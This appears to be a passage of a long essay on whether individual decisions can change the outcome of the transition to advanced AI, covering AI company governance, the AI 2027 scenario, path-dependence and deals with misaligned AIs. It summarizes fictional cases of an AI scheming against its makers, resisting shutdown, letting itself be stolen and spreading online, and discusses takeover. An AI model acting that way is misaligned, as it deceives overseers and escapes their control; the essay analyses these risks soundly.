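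It is less clear who would win a dispute. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) examined the arrangements in early October, before the share sale. The company's charter contained no way for shareholders to override the trust, so loops presumed that any such mechanism was in the trust's own agreement, which is not public. One of the trust's four board seats was vacant at the time, so if the three directors chosen by the trust had opposed the other three, Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken the tie.

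It is also unclear who decides whether to release a dangerous model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the legal scholar Kevin Frazier found no explicit rule that such questions go to Anthropic's board. The board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, the chief executive or someone he designates decides.

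Formal power over the leading companies is thus very concentrated, but the people who hold it may not be able to use it freely. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that helps build its successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without such AI. Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks a month after the filing, so competitive pressure leaves some room for choice, but a founder who wanted to stop for two years would have to persuade far more people.

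### The founding of OpenAI

Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that someone other than Google should develop it first. In December they and several others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. Musk later called hiring Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google, the linchpin of OpenAI's success. Sutskever had wavered because Google offered him far more money to stay.

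The founding of OpenAI looks more accidental than most large events in the history of AI. A handful of people started it, and one of the most important nearly declined to join. OpenAI went on to train the GPT models, and its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 began the public AI race. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so without OpenAI there would probably be no Anthropic, at least not with the same people.

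But much of this would plausibly have happened anyway. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out but had held it back. Google and Anthropic released rivals to ChatGPT within four months of its launch, which suggests the technology was nearly ready at several companies. Without OpenAI, chatbots might have reached the public a year or two later, from a company with less reason to hurry.

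OpenAI's founding probably changed which companies lead, how many there are and when they reached each stage. Sam Altman's email justified starting the laboratory by arguing that someone else would build advanced AI anyway, but starting it added a competitor. That could matter for alignment if extra time or fewer rivals would have helped, but not if technical difficulty settles the outcome.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

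On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors, including Sutskever, voted against him. If Sutskever had sided with Altman, the vote would have been tied. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and if two of them had stayed and supported Altman, the four would not have had a majority.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker notes that exactly how events unfolded remains contested, although an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety.

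The vote to dismiss Altman was close, and people often say the future of AI depended on a few votes, but the reversal was probably much less sensitive to small events. Employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and Microsoft had committed about $13 billion. Nearly all the staff wanted Altman back, and one person falling ill or changing their mind would not have altered that. If the board had refused to reinstate him, most employees might have gone on building the same models at Microsoft.

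A longer absence for Altman could still have made a difference. Emmett Shear, whom the board made interim chief executive, had said two months earlier that he wanted AI development to slow to a fifth of its speed or less. But his staff could have left him as easily as they threatened to leave the board. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, yet he was back within a week, so people with formal voting power can decide less than that power suggests.

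### Stanislav Petrov

Outside AI, the standard example of one person's decision settling the outcome is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellite system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missiles.

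Tensions were high that month because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov later said that his colleagues, unlike him, had purely military training and would have passed on the alarm. If he was right, the report could have depended on which officer was on duty.

It is much less certain that a different report would have caused a war. Petrov could not launch anything himself. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a launch would have needed confirmation from several systems, including ground radar. Russia had an obvious reason to say so, but the radars would still have detected no missiles.

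Suppose, for illustration, that another officer would have had a 50% chance of reporting an attack, and that Soviet leaders would then have had a 2% chance of launching without waiting for radar. Replacing Petrov would have raised the chance of nuclear war that night by one percentage point. That would make his decision one of the most important of the century, even though 99 times out of 100 replacing him would not have changed whether there was a war.

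### The vote in *AI 2027*

The fictional decision in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has probably shaped thinking about AI as much as any real one. In the scenario, a leading company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that secretly works against its makers. Researchers find suggestive but inconclusive evidence of this, and someone leaks their memo to the press. A committee of officials and company leaders must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

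The scenario has two endings from that point. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and AI eventually takes over and kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that let copies of Agent-4 coordinate in secret, brings in dozens of outside researchers, and catches the copies telling contradictory lies, and humans stay in control. If two committee members switched their votes, one ending would become the other.

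Kokotajlo and colleagues claim less for the two endings than many readers have inferred. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible at each step, and then looked for a more hopeful path from the same point. They think slowing down is the better choice but do not recommend everything that follows it. They do not say that such a vote would be close, or that the two endings are equally likely.

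The good ending also depends on what happens before and after the vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4 scheming, in which case the committee would have had nothing to vote on. After the vote to slow down, the researchers still have to expose Agent-4's lies and build a safe replacement.

A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes two main assumptions, so that OpenBrain's American rivals are only a month behind and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Before anyone orders a shutdown, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The president then has OpenBrain switch off every copy it is running, but Agent-4 survives elsewhere and later spreads across the internet. In this story the shutdown order looks like the turning point but comes weeks too late, because the last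 good chance to contain Agent-4 was to fix a security lapse that nobody noticed.

The forecast behind *AI 2027* has moved several times. When the scenario was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

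The largest change came in November 2026, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to outperform the best human researchers at AI research during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They calculate that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

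These revisions show how uncertain the forecasters were, not how much the date varies between branches. The argument that one choice is decisive does not depend on the year, but the year may affect who makes that choice. In a podcast by Rodriguez and Cox, one of the scenario's authors discusses a decision that falls to an American president in 2028 or 2029. In a July 2026 plan reported by Axios, the group calls for a slowdown that the United States and China can verify, with companies in several countries advancing together over many years. Neither of the scenario's endings includes such a slowdown.

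### Whether the effects last

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that a close decision by a powerful person could have lasting effects. He accepts that almost nothing in history has lasted, because rulers die, their heirs think differently, and inventions and foreign rivals upset every settlement. But he thinks advanced AI could remove these sources of change, so that history settles into one outcome, like a roulette ball that bounces unpredictably and then settles in one slot.

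His clearest mechanism is a constitution enforced by AI. A dominant power writes down the rules it wants, trains an AI to uphold them, and gives that AI control over the police and the army. It stores copies of the AI in many places so that nobody can destroy them all. Whenever a later version might have drifted, officials reload the original and ask it to check. This would be like having the framers of the American constitution available to settle every dispute about what they meant.

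Other mechanisms could also make early decisions last. Leaders who do not age would not have to hand over power, and people who can design their successors could choose the successors' values. Someone could also make one of their own beliefs unshakeable. Once people have made every important invention, no new one will upset the existing order. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first may keep them indefinitely.

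MacAskill adds that a temporary hold on power could become permanent. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, then use those twenty years to secure itself for forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible to reach.

This argument gives good reason to think that choices made with advanced AI could last, but weaker reason to think that today's decisions determine whether the transition succeeds. Most of the mechanisms need an AI that reliably does what somebody wants, so they work only after someone has solved much of the alignment problem. MacAskill expects most of this century's narrowing of possible futures to come from things other than extinction or AI takeover. Who controls aligned AI may depend heavily on small events even if the success of the transition does not.

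The effect of a decision made now must first survive years of ordinary competition before the transition. If half of that effect disappears each year, only about a thousandth remains after ten years. Late decisions would therefore matter most, but accidents would have less time to influence them.

One objection to MacAskill is that competition leads to the same outcome from different starting points. If less careful developers always get ahead, it hardly matters which company led in 2026. He can answer that competition stops once a single power dominates or everyone can defend what they have. But by then, competition may already have determined what kind of developer wins.

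Another objection is that people who start with different values might agree after enough reflection, particularly with wise AI advisers. MacAskill replies that some people will lock in their beliefs before they reflect, and that a dictator would never have to hear an opposing view. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes a companion essay in which he argues that the best futures are a narrow target that humanity could very possibly miss. Even if human reflection made successful outcomes more alike, it could not undo a failure, because misaligned AI would already be in control.

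### The case against turning points

A sceptic can say that people find turning points because they look for them afterwards. Hundreds of decisions precede any large event, and some are bound to be close. Writers choose the ones that make a good story. People tend to forget the close votes after which a rival did the same thing anyway, so the famous cases make close decisions seem to matter more than they usually do.

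Imagining an alternative in detail also makes it seem likelier. In a study published in 2001 by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, experts who worked through specific ways the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have ended more violently judged a violent ending more probable. A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* could have the same effect on its readers. But hindsight can favour the sceptic by making what happened seem likelier than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war, and those who had learned how it ended thought that ending had been more likely all along.

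The sceptic's best point is that investors, employees and voters choose who makes the decisions. A chief executive who wanted to halt development for years might never get the job, or might lose it within a week, as OpenAI's board lost its fight with Altman. If chance removed one leader, the same pressures would probably select another who would act in much the same way, so even a vote that looked close would have little effect.

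The sceptic's reply is strong for anything that unfolds over years, but replacing someone takes time. Petrov had minutes, and nobody could have replaced him before he reported. Studies of leaders' deaths also show that replacements sometimes govern differently, at least in autocracies. The sceptic's argument would fail in a crisis where a few people had to act within days and nobody could reverse their choice.

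A decision is rarely decisive unless several conditions hold together. Suppose that accidents could have reversed it with a chance of 30%, that nobody else would have produced the same effect with a chance of 30%, and that the effect would last until the transition with a chance of 30%. Suppose also that success and failure would then be close enough for it to matter with a chance of 5%. The chance that reversing this decision by accident would change the outcome is

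0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.14%

or about one in 740. That is a poor basis for saying that one decision settles everything. But if there were 200 such decisions, independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them could change the outcome in this way would be about 24%. The sceptic could be right about every famous turning point and still be wrong that the outcome is overdetermined.

### Telling real turning points from apparent ones

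Predictions made before a decision are better evidence of its importance than accounts written afterwards. If well-informed forecasters identify a decision as important in advance, and their estimates of the chance of success change substantially when they learn the result, hindsight cannot explain why the decision seems important. The change in their estimates would also have to last. On the weekend after Altman's dismissal, a forecaster might reasonably have expected OpenAI to become a very different company, but would have had to reverse most of that forecast a week later, after he was reinstated.

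Records can show whether a decision could easily have gone the other way. Minutes of a meeting might reveal that a director changed her mind after a chance conversation, or that she had held the same view for years and would have voted that way regardless. Petrov's case contains both kinds of evidence. Any officer could have noticed that five missiles were too few for a real attack, but Petrov thought his colleagues lacked the training that made him trust that reasoning.

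A historian can judge whether someone else would have acted by looking at what rivals were doing at the time. The chatbots that followed ChatGPT within four months are evidence that another company would soon have released one. If no rival had been within five years of releasing a chatbot, OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT would look far more important.

The best evidence would come from many similar, close decisions that went different ways. Jones and Olken could compare hundreds of assassination attempts, whereas only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and they watch and copy one another. To judge whether a single vote like the one in *AI 2027* settled the outcome, an observer would have to ask how far behind the nearest rival was, whether the committee's order would be obeyed, and whether a copy of the AI already existed elsewhere.

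## Whether safety work makes sense if the outcome is overdetermined

One researcher's career is a small event compared with the whole transition to advanced AI. If small events cannot change the outcome, it is unclear why anyone should spend a career on AI safety. Matolcsi put this question to Soares in 2024. He was trying to show that Soares's choice of work was inconsistent with a share of surviving worlds as low as 2⁻⁷⁵, not urging him to quit.

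### Accidents as a test of effort

Matolcsi began by pointing out that quantum chance decided that Soares's parents had him and not a less gifted sibling. If all the chance events of the past fifty years can change the probability of success by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, then his birth can't have changed it by more, so his life's work can't add more than that to the probability of success. By contrast, someone who pays for malaria nets can easily estimate how many years of life the nets save.

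Soares replied that he had been thinking of years, not decades, so Matolcsi redid the argument for a single year. He argued that even if no important researcher dies or falls seriously ill, somebody will lose a few weeks to sickness. He thought a branch luckier than 90% of the others would contain at least a hundredth of a year more work of Soares's quality than a branch of average luck.

The luckiest tenth of branches have a tenth of the total weight, so if the surviving share is 2⁻⁷⁵ overall, it can be at most ten times that among them, or about 2⁻⁷². A hundredth of a year of work therefore adds no more than about 2⁻⁷² to the chance of success, and a full year adds no more than about a hundred times as much. Matolcsi allowed a small margin and put the limit at 2⁻⁶², or about one in five quintillion.

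If failure would kill all eight billion people now alive, a year of work that raises the chance of success by 2⁻⁶² saves about two billionths of a life on average. A donor who gives $50,000 a year for malaria nets saves about ten lives, at roughly $5,000 each. Matolcsi accepted that AI work could still be the better choice because of the long-run stakes. At 2⁻⁶², a year of that work would save as many lives on average as the donation if success allowed about 5 × 10¹⁹ future lives. But if the surviving share were 2⁻¹⁰⁰, he thought Soares should work on malaria.

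Greenblatt argued in the opposite direction, from the value of the work to the surviving share. He supposed that the risk of takeover would be one in ten billion higher if Soares had never existed, since a smaller effect would be surprising for someone who had chosen this career. Soares's existence depended on a bit of quantum randomness about 35 years earlier (Greenblatt was guessing his age), so one lucky coin flip at that time could reduce the risk by one in ten billion, which is far more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

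For a branch point only ten years back, Greenblatt imagined using about ten flips to give Soares one more week of work, perhaps by changing the weather so that he avoids an illness. If a career lasts twenty years, the week is worth

1/52 × 1/20 × 1/10,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

Ten flips all go the right way in only one branch in 1,024, so this route adds about 10⁻¹⁶ to the surviving share. That is still more than three million times 2⁻⁷⁵, and Greenblatt was sure the flips had better uses.

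Greenblatt also pointed out a weakness in his own argument. The one in ten billion is an average over logical facts that nobody knows yet, such as how hard alignment is. Depending on those facts, Soares could be very helpful or useless. For example, there might be a one in ten million chance that the facts are favourable and Soares's work raises the surviving share by one in a thousand. The average effect is then one in ten billion, although the true effect is zero in nearly every case. The argument therefore puts a lower limit on the expected surviving share, but not on the actual one.

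### Soares's replies

Soares asked what the degree of determination had to do with whether to give up. Someone in a fully deterministic universe who did not know whether it would survive, he said, would have no reason to give up on it. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus responded similarly to the claim that a sick man fated to recover need not call a doctor, saying that calling the doctor may be part of how he is fated to recover.

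This is a good answer to fatalism, but Matolcsi wasn't a fatalist. He was using accidents to measure what effort achieves. If patients who happened to miss their pills recovered as often as those who took them, that would be evidence that the pills do nothing, even in a deterministic world.

Soares's other reply deals with this better. He agreed that the surviving share is well above 2⁻⁷⁵ in some situations he considered plausible, and said that his choices get their meaning from the situations in which they affect survival. A doctor who can't tell which patients have a treatable infection may reasonably give all of them antibiotics to save a few, even though the drug does nothing for most. Likewise, a safety researcher can believe that the work is probably futile and still do it for the cases where it isn't.

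Another reason to work on alignment, which mattmacdermott suggested in a comment on Matolcsi's post, is that the life's work of many people might make a difference even if one person's can't. People could work on alignment for whatever reasons make them vote. One vote almost never decides a national election, but thousands of people with similar views may be weighing the same considerations, and under some decision theories each of them should choose as if choosing for all of them.

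The effects of accidents don't show how much a whole group contributes, because chance rarely makes everyone in it fall ill at once. For example, 2,000 researchers might each add 0.0001 to humanity's capacity in the threshold model, bringing it to 1 when the difficulty is 0.9. If accidents typically shift it by 0.01, capacity is ten standard deviations above the difficulty, and losing one researcher lowers the share of branches that succeed by less than one part in 10²⁴. If all 2,000 quit, capacity falls to 0.8 and practically every branch fails.

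Matolcsi had anticipated this kind of answer and thought it would be awkward for Soares. Matolcsi had claimed some credit for a future rescue, arguing that our willingness to give up resources to save other branches is correlated with luckier people's willingness to do the same for ours. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning house and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. Soares thought the child deserved almost no credit for the rescue. Matolcsi asked how Soares could dismiss that correlation between decisions and still justify his own work by its correlation with the work of people in branches where the outcome is close.

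He thought the comparison with the child was fair if the rescuers came from a much wiser civilization that had split off long ago, but not if they were genetic copies of people alive now. The argument from voting doesn't depend on other branches, though. Researchers in a single branch read the same essays and apply for the same grants, so their decisions are probably linked much more closely than the child's and the fireman's.

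### What a little more capacity is worth

Much of this disagreement disappears in the threshold model. With a capacity of 1 and a difficulty equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the density of difficulty is 0.5 throughout the range. If researchers raise capacity by 0.001, the credence in success rises by

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. The amount of chance variation, *s*, makes no difference to this figure. It affects only how the benefit is spread over the possible difficulties.

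| Chance variation *s* | Largest rise in the surviving share | Chance that the rise is at least half as large | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percentage points | 0.05% | 0.05 points |
| 0.01 | 4 points | 1.2% | 0.05 points |
| 0.1 | 0.4 points | 12% | 0.05 points |

If there are no accidents, the extra work saves every branch when the difficulty is between 1 and 1.001, and makes no difference otherwise. The outcome is then completely overdetermined, but the work is worth exactly as much as it would be in a more chaotic world, so Soares was right that overdetermination is no reason to stop.

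The argument from voting adds little once people average over the unknown difficulty. Together, the 2,000 researchers raise capacity by 0.2 and credence by 10 percentage points, or 0.005 points per researcher. One researcher deciding alone raises capacity by 0.0001, and multiplying that by 0.5, the rise in credence per unit of capacity, also gives 0.005 points.

But the model also supports Matolcsi, because the mean surviving share after a failure is proportional to *s* times the same density. If extra capacity has a reasonable value, the density can't be tiny, so the mean share could be as low as 2⁻⁷⁵ only if *s* were about 5 × 10⁻²³. Sick leave alone makes *s* larger than that. In a field of 10,000 people whose capacity is proportional to the work they do in a year, one missed week changes capacity by about two parts in a million. Even if *s* were no larger than that, the mean share would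 be about one in a million. A person who thinks safety work is worth doing for its effect on the outcome should therefore not expect the surviving share to be astronomically small.

Soares can still be right that another 0.001 of capacity is useless in the cases he had in mind, where humanity falls far short. Matolcsi's argument concerns the average across cases, including near misses. They could disagree about how likely a near miss is.

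That question also determines how useful the work is. Someone who thinks the difficulty is equally likely to be below 0.5 or above 1.5 has a 50% credence in success, but the probability density at 1 is zero, so a little more capacity would not improve the odds. RussellThor's two possibilities were that alignment is almost impossible or that it is easy. If it is easy, he thought, the remaining danger is mostly that people destroy themselves in some other way, for example with AI too weak to take over, and effort should go into preventing that.

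### Returns on a problem of unknown difficulty

The even spread between 0 and 2 is a convenient assumption, but real uncertainty about difficulty is usually wider. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the value of a little more effort on problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture, and writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is different because, although it is hard, people can estimate what it would cost.

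His model also has a threshold. A certain amount of resources solves the problem completely, and anything less achieves nothing. He counts a problem as having unknown difficulty if no tenfold range contains more than about 30% of the probability. A person's beliefs, drawn on a scale where each step is a doubling, should then form a broad, smooth curve, and he approximates its middle by a flat line. If the difficulty lies between *x* and *y*, the chance of success with total resources *z* is

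ln(*z* ÷ *x*) ÷ ln(*y* ÷ *x*)

and one more unit of resources adds

1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*y* ÷ *x*))

Every doubling of the total is therefore worth the same, wherever it starts. Economists call this logarithmic returns.

In the earlier example, alignment takes between 100 and 100 million years of skilled work, and humanity is on course to do 100,000. The chance of success is then 50%, and doubling the work raises it by five percentage points. One extra year adds about one in 1.4 million to the chance of success, and a forty-year career adds about one in 35,000. If humanity were on course to do only 1,000 years of work, an extra year would add about one in 14,000, so the same person achieves far more in a small field.

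If failure would kill everyone now alive, a gain of one in 1.4 million is worth nearly 6,000 lives a year on average, compared with ten from the malaria donations. The range of difficulty is invented, but the estimate could be a few hundred times too high and safety work would still save more lives on average. The estimate would be too high if a new researcher took a job that someone almost as good would have done, or if the work also helped companies build dangerous AI sooner.

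The figure also assumes that alignment is possible. A reader questioned this assumption by asking how long someone would have to practise a spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. Cotton-Barratt agreed that this was a gap and suggested multiplying the value of the work by the probability that the problem can be solved. If that probability is 40%, an extra year of work on alignment adds about one in 3.5 million.

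Cotton-Barratt treated the difficulty as fixed and left out luck, but he thought including it would not change the answer much. The threshold model supports this, since chance variation in that model did not change the value of extra capacity. He was more worried about problems where the minimum or maximum amount of work needed is known. For instance, if no method could be trusted without at least 10,000 years of routine testing, the first few doublings of work would achieve nothing.

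*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (2022) uses logarithmic returns to question claims that one problem is far easier to make progress on than another. Anyone who says that extra effort achieves a hundred times more on one problem than on another must think the first is unusually tractable, returns are far from logarithmic, or nobody has a workable plan for the second. Matolcsi's limit of 2⁻⁶² for a year of work is about three trillion times lower than one in 1.4 million. Accepting it would require knowing that the difficulty of alignment is nowhere near what humanity can manage, and the evidence is too mixed to show this.

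### Deciding by quantum coin flip

If nearly all the branches from today would end the same way, people could try to make them differ on purpose. Nuño Sempere proposed this in February 2022 in *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*. A quantum coin flip could decide something large enough to make the branches' fates differ. Using a quantum random number generator to choose the colour of a house wouldn't help, because both branches would face the same danger. If each of two branches has a 50% chance of survival and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 75%, though each branch's own chance is still 50%.

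Some of Sempere's suggestions would add randomness everywhere, for instance by having the website random.org draw its numbers from quantum events. Others targeted particular decisions. For example, the funder Open Philanthropy could have let a quantum device decide whether to invest in OpenAI. A summer programme called ESPR did something similar on a small scale in about 2019, when it admitted some of its students by quantum lottery.

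*“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox* earlier made a related proposal for whole civilizations. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no aliens although the universe seems to have room for many. Perhaps they all made the same fatal mistake, and we will make it too because we reason as they did. To avoid this, the paper proposes deciding at random which technologies to develop. If 100 civilizations have perished, about seven random yes-or-no choices would give us at best a 1% chance of avoiding their mistake. Misaligned AI is a poor candidate for the mistake because it would probably spread through space and be visible.

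A commenter objected with the example of an exam in which students must guess which fruit the examiner is thinking of. A student who knows that an equally clever student has already failed should name the second most likely fruit rather than guess at random. The commenter then partly withdrew the objection, because students who don't know whether anyone went before them can do better by randomizing. If the fruit is equally likely to be an apple or a pear and two such students both say "apple", the chance that at least one passes is 50%. If each flips a coin instead, that chance rises to 75%.

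Whether this is an improvement depends on what people want. In *Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio*, ten identical people in ten universes are tied to railway tracks. One button has a 10% chance of saving all ten, and a quantum button is certain to save exactly one. Each saves one life on average. But if there is a chance *p* that the survivor could travel to the other universes and revive the other nine, the quantum button saves 1 + 9*p* lives on average. No known physics allows such travel, so the advantage depends on finding some other way for survivors to help.

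Sempere later became less enthusiastic because there are so many branches that at least one probably survives anyway, and because chance already makes branches differ by changing who is born. That effect matters less for a transition only a few years away.

More variety could also make the worst branches worse, which matters to people who care most about preventing extreme suffering. Randomizing also lowers the overall chance of success whenever one option looks better than the other. If a government is 55% confident that the first of two policies leads to success and the second to failure, and 45% confident of the reverse, choosing the first gives a 55% chance of success. A quantum coin guarantees that half the branches succeed, but it lowers the overall chance to 50%. Any help from the surviving half would have to make up for those five percentage points.

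## What the surviving share can pay for

Survivors could help people in failed branches by making a deal with the misaligned AIs there, devoting some of their own resources to the aims of any AI that spared its humans. For a paperclipper, they would make paperclips. Nothing travels between the branches. An AI in a failed branch would spare people because it predicted that survivors elsewhere reward AIs that do so, or, in Matolcsi's version, because it might be inside one of the survivors' simulations. The rescue budget is the total that survivors could offer, whether or not they would want to. If they were willing, the surviving share would limit how much help they could provide.

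### The payment condition

Let *p* be the surviving share, so that misaligned AI controls 1 − *p* of the branches. In each failed branch, sparing humans costs the AI a fraction *c* of its universe, meaning everything it could ever reach from Earth. In each successful branch, the survivors pay a fraction *x* of theirs. Suppose the AI values resources linearly, so that twice as many paperclips are twice as good, whichever branch they are in. By sparing humans it loses (1 − *p*)*c* across the failed branches and gains *px* across the successful ones. The deal is worth its while if

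*x* ≥ *c*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

Survivors can trade away at most everything they own, so *x* is at most 1. When *p* is small, they can therefore get at most a fraction *p* of the universe in each failed branch in return.

An AI that left humans a single star system would give up about 10⁻²⁴ of the universe, by Soares's estimate, and people would have sunlight for billions of years. But an AI that kept the Earth habitable might also have to build its first factories and space probes more slowly, and it would lose much more from that delay than from giving up one star.

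Ord (2021) explains why in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Space is expanding faster and faster, so a signal sent from Earth today can never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light years away. The region within that distance, which Ord calls the affectable universe, holds less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can currently observe. It loses about one part in five billion of its galaxies each year, according to Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Matolcsi uses this figure, 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, as the loss from a year's delay.

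The table shows what fraction of their universe the survivors would have to pay.

| Surviving share *p* | A star system (*c* = 10⁻²⁴) | A year's delay (*c* = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 20% |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | about 4% | more than everything |

If a fifth of branches succeed, the survivors can cover either a star or a year's delay with resources they would never miss. If only one in a billion succeeds, a star still takes very little of what they have, but a year's delay takes a fifth of it, and Matolcsi agreed that the trade becomes difficult at that point.

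The condition also explains why Soares put the limit for buying a star at 75 coin flips, since at about that point the surviving share falls below one star's fraction of the universe. His number is rounded. If a star is 10⁻²⁴ of the universe, the limit is nearly 80 flips, which is why the table shows a star taking only 4% of the surviving share at 75. The affectable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars, and if it contained exactly that many, the limit would be 70 flips.

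For a year's delay, the limit is only about 32 flips, or a surviving share of about one in four billion. In the invented example of a war over Taiwan, one branch in 100,000 succeeded, which is about 17 flips. Survivors with that share could obtain a year's delay by giving up one part in 50,000 of their universe. The outcome could therefore be overdetermined, with 99.999% of branches failing, and the survivors could still have enough resources to rescue the rest.

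### How much delay to pay for

Keeping the Earth livable may delay an AI by less than a year. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI could burn the Earth's plants and animals for energy and so reach galaxies it would otherwise miss. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that killing humans would gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth of its resources. He expected the delay to be closer to a month than a year, or only hours or days on views like Soares's, in which AI develops extremely fast.

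Greenblatt reached similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thought the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only about a trillionth of the AI's resources, although many people would not count that as survival. If one branch in a billion succeeds, the survivors give up 1.7% of their universe for a month's delay and about 0.05% for a day's. So the faster an AI can build its industry, the less the survivors give up to make it wait for people.

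These estimates assume that the AI has no rivals. If aliens are also expanding towards us, each year of delay lets them take territory that the AI would have reached first. Matolcsi reasoned that such aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since they would otherwise have arrived already, and estimated that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of a universe. If the surviving share is one in a billion, the survivors would need ten universes to compensate the AI for a year's delay at that upper limit, and 83% of one for a month's.

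An AI with rivals on Earth could lose much more by sparing people. If several AIs are racing to build industry and cannot agree to slow down, one that waits a month may lose most of its share to the others. An AI that has not yet secured control may also find it safer to kill people than to leave them free to build a competitor. If sparing them raised its risk of defeat by one percentage point, its expected loss would be about 1% of the universe, and survivors could compensate it only if their share were also at least about 1%. Matolcsi conceded that his offer would probably not prevent violence during a takeover.

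A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that even a billionth of the reachable galaxies could be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. An AI with linear values would not give that up just because it is a small fraction. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI would spare people because doing so would take few of its resources, but not to the exchange, in which the AI gets back more than it gives up.

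### Running more simulations

Matolcsi had suggested that survivors could make up for a low share by running more simulations, until a young AI thought it more likely than not that it was in one. Lucius Bushnaq replied in the comments that "two can play this game". An AI that wins can also simulate its own past, and it wins in many more branches. If survivors run *s* simulations in each successful branch, the AI needs only about

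*s* × *p* ÷ *p*′

simulations in each of its own branches to keep its younger self confident that the chance of being in a human simulation is no more than *p*′. Suppose that one branch in a million succeeds and that survivors run a trillion simulations in each. The AI can hold the chance down to 1% with 100 million simulations per branch, 10,000 times fewer than the survivors run.

Bushnaq compared this to a dispute between Alice and Bob over a chocolate pie. If Alice would win a fight with probability 1 − *p*, the two may settle on giving Bob a slice of roughly size *p*. Bob can't enlarge his slice by promising to simulate Alice many times if he wins. Bushnaq concluded that the humans' share likewise stays on the order of *p*, even if that is enough for only one year of survival instead of a billion.

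The payment condition leads to the same conclusion because it does not include the number of simulations. Soares likewise argued that an AI that cares about the outside world will compare policies by how many paperclips each one gets it, not by how many of its copies are in simulations.

Matolcsi replied that he was asking to use only part of humanity's share for rescue, and Greenblatt thought that one part in 100 million of the expected resources should be enough. Matolcsi also thought the AI would find it hard to outbid humanity, because it would have to run simulations and also reward the young AIs in them. Some people would give many planets to save one Earth, but an AI with linear values would not.

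He still preferred many simulations to one, in case the first AI to take over is less consistent than the theory assumes. A million simulations that each offer ten planets take about the same resources as one that offers ten million, and some AIs might be influenced more by the odds of being in a simulation than by the size of the offer.

### Close and distant survivors

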